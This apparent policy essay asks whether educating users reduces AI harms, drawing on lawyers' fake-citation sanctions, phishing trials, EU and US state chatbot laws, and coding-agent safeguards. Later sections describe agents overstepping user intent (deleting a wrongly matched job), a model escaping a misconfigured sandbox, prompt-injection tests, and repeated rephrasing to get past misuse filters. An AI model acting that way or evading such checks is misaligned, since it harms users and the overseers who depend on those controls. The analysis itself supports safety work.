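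The other case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, is from Delaware. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and shorten arguments, left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, and filed the brief without checking the sources himself. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, more than 200 of the firm's employees had completed its training in AI ethics.

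Opposing lawyers reported the errors within five days. The next day the firm filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The brief cited one decision for a general principle about the financial interests of company officers, but that decision was about using company money for personal benefit and didn't contain the principle. Judge Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that a lawyer can't hand the duty to verify to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program.

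In November she ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. She didn't send him on another course, because he had already taken several and helped to run the firm's training. Like the trained physicians in Pakistan, he must have had enough information about what AI gets wrong.

These two cases show that lawyers who know about invented citations don't always check for them. They can't show that such training has no effect, because large firms file thousands of documents a year, and untrained lawyers might have filed ten times as many bad briefs.

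The Delaware ruling also gives other firms a good reason to offer training, whether or not it prevents errors. Under the court's rules, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but Will excused this firm because of its AI policy and training.

### Rare errors, late feedback and other people's losses

The supervisor's task differs between the three systems in ways that affect how likely people are to do it well.

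| | Driver | Programmer | Person filing in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system goes wrong | Rarely on any one trip | Probably in a small share of commands | Possibly several times in a long document |
| When the user finds out | Within seconds, sometimes in a crash | At once, or much later if data has leaked | Days or months later, often from an opponent |
| Who bears the cost | The driver, passengers and other road users | The user, the employer and its customers | The client, the opponent and the court, plus the filer if the judge imposes a penalty |

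Errors are probably most common in legal work. If the Princeton researchers' rate of 6.57% applied to each citation, a brief with 30 citations would contain two invented ones on average. A lawyer who checked even one such brief would learn that checking is worthwhile. A driver, by contrast, might go for months without having to correct the car, and each time the driver glances at a phone and nothing happens, looking away seems safer.

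Drivers also have the hardest job, because they have to keep watching and can't do the checking afterwards. A lawyer can set aside time to look up each citation in a database that is independent of the AI. A programmer's job is in between. The agent waits for an answer, so the programmer has time to think, but whether a command is dangerous may depend on details that the prompt doesn't show.

Trained lawyers still file work with common, easily checked errors. Part of the reason may be that other people bear most of the harm, which was Herley's point about employees and phishing. Suppose that checking 30 citations takes two and a half hours, worth $1,000 of a lawyer's time, and that skipping the check carries a 1% chance of a sanction. A $2,500 fine then costs the lawyer an average of $25 per brief, far less than the check. Even the Oregon penalty would average only about $1,100 per brief,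 slightly more than the check. Most lawyers also care about their reputation and their clients, which is presumably why most of them do check.

Drivers, by contrast, risk their own lives, and some still fall asleep at the wheel. A personal stake is evidently not enough when the danger seems remote. Unlike drivers and programmers, lawyers have an opponent with a strong motive to read their work closely. Other lawyers found the errors made at both of the firms with AI training.

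## What the evidence implies for AI safety measures that depend on users

AI companies, employers and lawmakers expect users to check AI outputs, supervise agents that act on their behalf, resist people who use AI to deceive them, and obey rules on AI use. The evidence on driving, phishing and warnings is more relevant to some of these tasks than to others.

| Job | Closest evidence | How well it transfers | Main difference |
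|---|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | Experiments with AI users, court filings | Directly, but most trials were small | Errors change as models improve |
| Supervising agents | Browser warnings, app permissions, partly automated cars | Well for loss of attention, poorly for the effect of lessons | A command can wait for an answer, a moving car can't |
| Resisting deception | Phishing trials | Well for emails, less well for conversations | A chatbot can adapt to each person |
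| Obeying usage rules | Courses for traffic offenders, law firms' AI training | Weakly for careless users, not at all for malicious ones | Malicious users already know the rules |

### How far the evidence transfers

Researchers have studied how people check AI outputs by testing AI users directly, so we don't need to rely on analogies. In these studies, lessons in AI literacy had mixed results. Phishing training is a poor guide to how well people can learn to check outputs, because attackers write emails to deceive the reader, whereas a chatbot's mistakes aren't aimed at anyone and users can often look up the answer elsewhere. A lesson that teaches one concrete step, such as opening every court decision a brief cites, may therefore be more likely to work than a lesson on spotting phishing. People still have to take the step, and lawyers at two firms that had AI training did not.

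The app experiment, the browser records and the coding-agent study all suggest that people supervising agents will pay less attention to requests they see all the time. It is less clear whether lessons would help, because none of these studies randomly assigned users to a lesson on dangerous commands. The students in the app experiment did well at first with a short list of forbidden permissions, and a similar list might help programmers for a while.

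But no list can cover everything an agent might do. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That command would look routine to anyone who didn't remember the right job's exact name. The comparison with cars may be too pessimistic, since a programmer can take a minute to think and a driver can't, but it may also be too optimistic, because one programmer can run several agents at once.

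The phishing results apply well to AI-written emails, because the recipient faces the same choice whatever wrote the text. The 1.7-point effect in San Diego is a reasonable starting estimate for lessons against such emails. Conversations are harder to judge, because the trials didn't test chatbots, which can answer objections, or cloned voices on the phone, which have no web address to inspect. A fixed procedure, such as ringing a relative back on a known number, may work better than lessons on spotting fakes because it doesn't require anyone to recognise one, but this is a guess.

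There is little evidence on whether education makes people obey rules. Education for licensed drivers reduced traffic offences by about 4% at best, and at a Swiss company deterrent emails worked about as well as lessons on phishing. Careless users may respond to consequences at least as much as to explanations. A company that runs its own AI service can enforce its rules more closely than the police can enforce a speed limit, because software can check every request.

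None of this applies to deliberate misuse. A criminal who asks a model to write malicious software knows the rules forbid it, and a better understanding of AI might make him more effective. Suppose a service has 10 million users and one in 100,000 wants help with a serious crime. A course that made everyone else perfectly careful would leave the danger from those 100 people unchanged.

### Harms that add up and harms that need one failure

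The value of a small improvement in users' behaviour depends on how the harm arises. Some harms add up person by person. If 1,000 pupils each accept ten wrong answers a year, a lesson that prevents 8% of these mistakes prevents 800 a year. Each pupil who avoids a mistake benefits, whatever the others do.

Other harms need only one failure. One stolen password can let an attacker into a hospital's network, and one approved command can publish a company's source code. If n people each have a probability p of failing, independently of each other, then

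chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a phishing email reaches 20 people, each with a 10% chance of clicking. The chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.90²⁰, or 88%. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, the chance of at least one click falls to 1 − 0.917²⁰, or 82%. Training has cut the expected number of clicks by 17% but the chance of at least one click by only 6%. To halve that chance, training would have to bring each person's chance of clicking below 3%.

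The assumption of independence matters because everyone receives the same lure, so their clicks may be correlated. Suppose half of all lures fool 20% of readers and the other half fool nobody. The average click rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one click falls to 49% because half of the attacks fail completely. Training that cut everyone's risk by the same 17% would lower that chance by less than one percentage point. In this example, correlation makes a successful attack less likely but also makes training less useful.

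A small reduction in each person's risk lowers the group's risk by a larger proportion when failures are already rare. If each of the 20 people had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1.98%. Cutting each person's risk by 17% would lower that chance to 1.65%, a reduction of almost 17%. So training can be a useful extra layer once other measures have made individual failures rare, but it adds little when it is almost certain that somebody will fail.

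### AI literacy and human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty in Article 4. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The official explanation is that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden, especially for small companies. It doesn't discuss whether literacy measures reduce harm.

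Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises in *AI literacy* that the law prescribes no course format or certificate. It warns, though, that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if harm results. It recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part, and regularly evaluating whether it met its goals. A company can easily keep attendance records for a course that changes nothing, and the annual security course in San Diego would have produced good records too. Evaluation is more useful, provided that companies measure the errors people make rather than their quiz scores.

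Training organisations are glad that the duty survived. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the outcome and calls the change pragmatic. AI Campus offers AI courses, so it has an interest in keeping the duty, but it is right that a flexible rule allows lessons tailored to a particular job.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. That includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. The experiments with physicians give little reason to think awareness is enough, since trained physicians still did worse when the advice they received was flawed. A provider that took the article seriously would test whether overseers catch errors planted in the system's output.

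The 2026 regulation postponed the duties on high-risk systems but did not rewrite Article 14. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of these duties where other product laws already give equal protection. The delay gives researchers time to find out which designs make oversight work.

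The same regulation handles deliberate misuse differently, without relying on users to obey. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Where a system could foreseeably produce such images, its provider must have "reasonable and adequate" technical safeguards. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces. The regulation also bans people from using AI to make this material.

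### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Some American states go further and require repeated reminders from companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on such chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

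MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), written before Hawaii's governor had signed its bill, compares how often the chatbots must remind people:

| Required reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

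California's reminder must tell minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. It is required only in continuing conversations, and only when the company knows the user is a minor. A teenager who chats for two hours every evening might therefore never see it.

The laws aim at a real problem, although its size is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 150,000 out of every 100 million, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The reminders are based on the idea that people would become less attached if they remembered they were talking to an AI.

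The best evidence on such notices comes from a test of political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults hold a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no notice, a prominent label on AI-generated content, or the same label with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and hide this goal. They measured support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

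| Notice | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 points |

This null result is more informative than most in the literature on user education. After adjustment, the 90% interval for the label's effect ran from about two points less persuasion to two points more, so a large benefit is very unlikely. People did notice the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it. But nearly everyone without a label also knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave most people no new information.

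The notice about intent did give people new information, and it halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, but that doesn't show that people got better at recognising bad arguments. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, so some people may have discounted good arguments along with weak ones. Real manipulators also won't volunteer their intentions. A law could require campaigns to disclose them, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that an operator can mislead, and that the notice may become less effective as people get used to it.

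Their experiment did not test attachment or repeated reminders. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo address both in an opinion paper, arguing that the evidence doesn't support the reminders. People in relationships with chatbots already know their companion isn't human, they say in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, and some confide in it because it isn't human and they expect it not to judge them. A reminder during an emotional conversation might leave a lonely person feeling more alone, and the two researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. These effects are plausible but haven't been measured, and the researchers want studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them.

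Other studies show that statements about a chatbot's nature can change how people respond. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people found chatbots less likable and trusted them less on factual matters when the chatbots described themselves as AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner online. In emotional conversations, the AI's answers created more closeness than humans' answers did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

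These results are consistent with each other if a label works mainly by correcting a mistaken belief. Users who think a chatbot is a person need to be told it isn't, and one clear notice at the start would do that. Repeating the notice every three hours adds little for users who already know. These studies did not test whether periodic reminders reduce dependence, but a state could find out by requiring companies to vary the timing of reminders at random.

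States have also begun to regulate how chatbots behave. Oregon and Washington extended their rules to chatbot design and to features that keep people engaged (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). California enacted limits on chatbot sessions in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York followed in October with a law that, from 1 January 2027, bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm.

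A ban on harmful features protects even teenagers who ignore every notice. But New York's law also requires companies to verify users' ages and then delete the data, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Adults will presumably have to prove their age too, and mistakes will shut some of them out or let some children in. These design rules are too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent.

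### Safeguards that don't rely on vigilance

The most detailed figures on a safeguard that works without the user's attention come from coding agents. Anthropic tested the automated check that has since replaced most approval prompts on the dangerous commands from its study of paid testers. It reports that the check blocked 89% of the commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and did not get worse in longer sessions. Among real sessions that safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those with the check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This second comparison is weaker because users chose which mode to use.

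The check does less well on subtler mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed one, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, but few people seem to be that careful.

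An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested the check against instructions hidden in web pages and files and meant to take control of an agent. With the check on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the check off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Training a model to resist these attacks protects even users who don't know the attacks exist.

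Restricted environments for agents take work to maintain and can have security gaps. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got onto the internet from a misconfigured test environment in Britain that was supposed to be isolated. The escape caused no direct harm, but an ordinary company setting up its own restricted environment could easily make a similar mistake.

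Misuse filters check requests and answers, and block those that seem to help with crimes such as cyberattacks. A determined person can rephrase a request and try again. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through (1 − 0.90¹⁰). The company can lower that chance by closing the account after a few attempts. Filters also hinder legitimate users. If one request in 100,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, it blocks about 400 harmless requests for every malicious one it receives.

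Filters offer little protection once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run the model without the filters. A developer can instead leave dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of the training data. This could make the model less dangerous than it would otherwise be, but it might still be better at hacking than its predecessor if its general abilities had improved.

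Leaving out such material would probably also make a model less useful to people who look for security flaws to fix them. Someone who has the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A company can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw one that runs on its own servers.

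Driverless cars remove the supervisor. The driverless taxi company Waymo reports that its cars are in roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. No driving course has achieved a reduction close to that. However, Waymo analysed its own cars, and the comparison depends on how well it matched the roads and conditions. Even if the true reduction were half as large, it would match the largest estimate for graduated licensing.

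Driverless cars also make mistakes that human drivers rarely make. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Later that month it issued two safety recalls. Cars that run the same software can all have the same fault, whereas one driver's carelessness doesn't make others careless. But a company can also repair its whole fleet with one update, while a driving school has to teach each new driver separately.

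### Replace education, improve it or combine it with design

People who want to replace education with design can point to evidence that design works much better. Email warnings cut dangerous clicks by about two-thirds in the ETH trial, and the automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Cranor likewise advises taking people out of security-critical tasks where possible, and Ho and colleagues say a company with little money should spend it on technical measures before training. The case for replacing education is strongest where one failure can do great damage and engineers know how to prevent it.

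Supporters of better education reply that most lessons so far have been poor. Prümmer and colleagues blame current training methods for the gap between what people know and what they do. The French workshop and the emails to students in Chile had better results, and both taught people something they could use immediately. More lessons of this kind are worth testing, but it is too early to rely on them, because neither study measured harm and the exercises at the American financial firm did no better than lectures.

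Many institutions combine the two. Anthropic uses the automated check but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and the check goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The second layer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

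If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. People and software apparently struggled with the same commands. The testers had seen a stream of routine requests, so the result doesn't show how well they would do if the software passed them only a few difficult cases, with an explanation of what might go wrong. A company could test this by occasionally planting a harmless fake among those cases.

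#### When small effects are worth having

Defenders of training often say that a small effect is still worth having if the lesson is short, and they are right about harms that add up. Suppose 1,000 employees each spend ten minutes a year on a lesson, 167 hours in total, and without it each would accept ten wrong AI answers a year that take an hour each to correct. The lesson saves as much time as it takes if it prevents 1.7% of those mistakes, and no trial discussed here is large enough to rule out an effect of that size.

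However, the calculation leaves out two ways that lessons can do harm. A lesson can make people reject good answers, as the text in Estonia did. When an AI system is usually right, those rejections can do more harm than the errors the lesson prevents. An institution may also give people more freedom because they have taken a course, as American states did when they let driving-course graduates get a licence early. A manager who lets staff run agents without restrictions after a lesson of perhaps ten minutes would be taking the same risk, and the harm could far outweigh the time spent on the lesson.

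#### Reporting and consent

Besides preventing mistakes, teaching can help users report problems that software has missed, and a single report can be enough to alert defenders. If 20 people each have a 10% chance of reporting a phishing email, the chance of at least one report is 88%. Similarly, one report of an AI agent leaking files could lead a company to fix the fault for everybody.

This argument is a stronger case for an easy way to report than for long courses. Raising each person's chance of reporting from 10% to 11.7% would increase the chance of at least one report by only about four points, to 92%. Employees in the ETH trial reported many emails once they had a convenient button, while the financial firm's training produced no significant increase in reports. People still need to know that the button exists and what it is for, but explaining that takes only a few sentences.

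Consent is another reason to inform people, even when the information doesn't make them safer. Patients have a claim to know that an AI system helped with their diagnosis, and voters have a claim to know that a campaign has told a chatbot to change their minds. Consent can also justify the AI label in the British experiment, although the label did not reduce persuasion. But people must take in the information for their consent to count. Someone who approves a dangerous command without reading it has not meaningfully agreed to the result, and a company shouldn't use that approval to shift the blame onto the user.

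#### When technical safeguards fail

Defenders of education are also right that technical safeguards fail. If a programmer's agent proposed 25 dangerous commands a year, the illustrative number used earlier, 21 or 22 would get through at the testers' rate. At the automated check's rate, between two and three would get through, with about a 95% chance of at least one. Neither rate is low enough if a single command could ruin the company.

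Better training is unlikely to close that gap. Even if a course tripled the testers' catch rate to 41%, about 15 of the 25 commands would get through. A restricted environment could keep most of them from doing serious damage, and regular backups would make deletions reversible. A company can also block the agent from taking the few actions that nobody can undo, such as sending confidential files to a stranger. Anthropic's check now includes a category of actions blocked this way, so a user who wants to send secrets outside the company has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.
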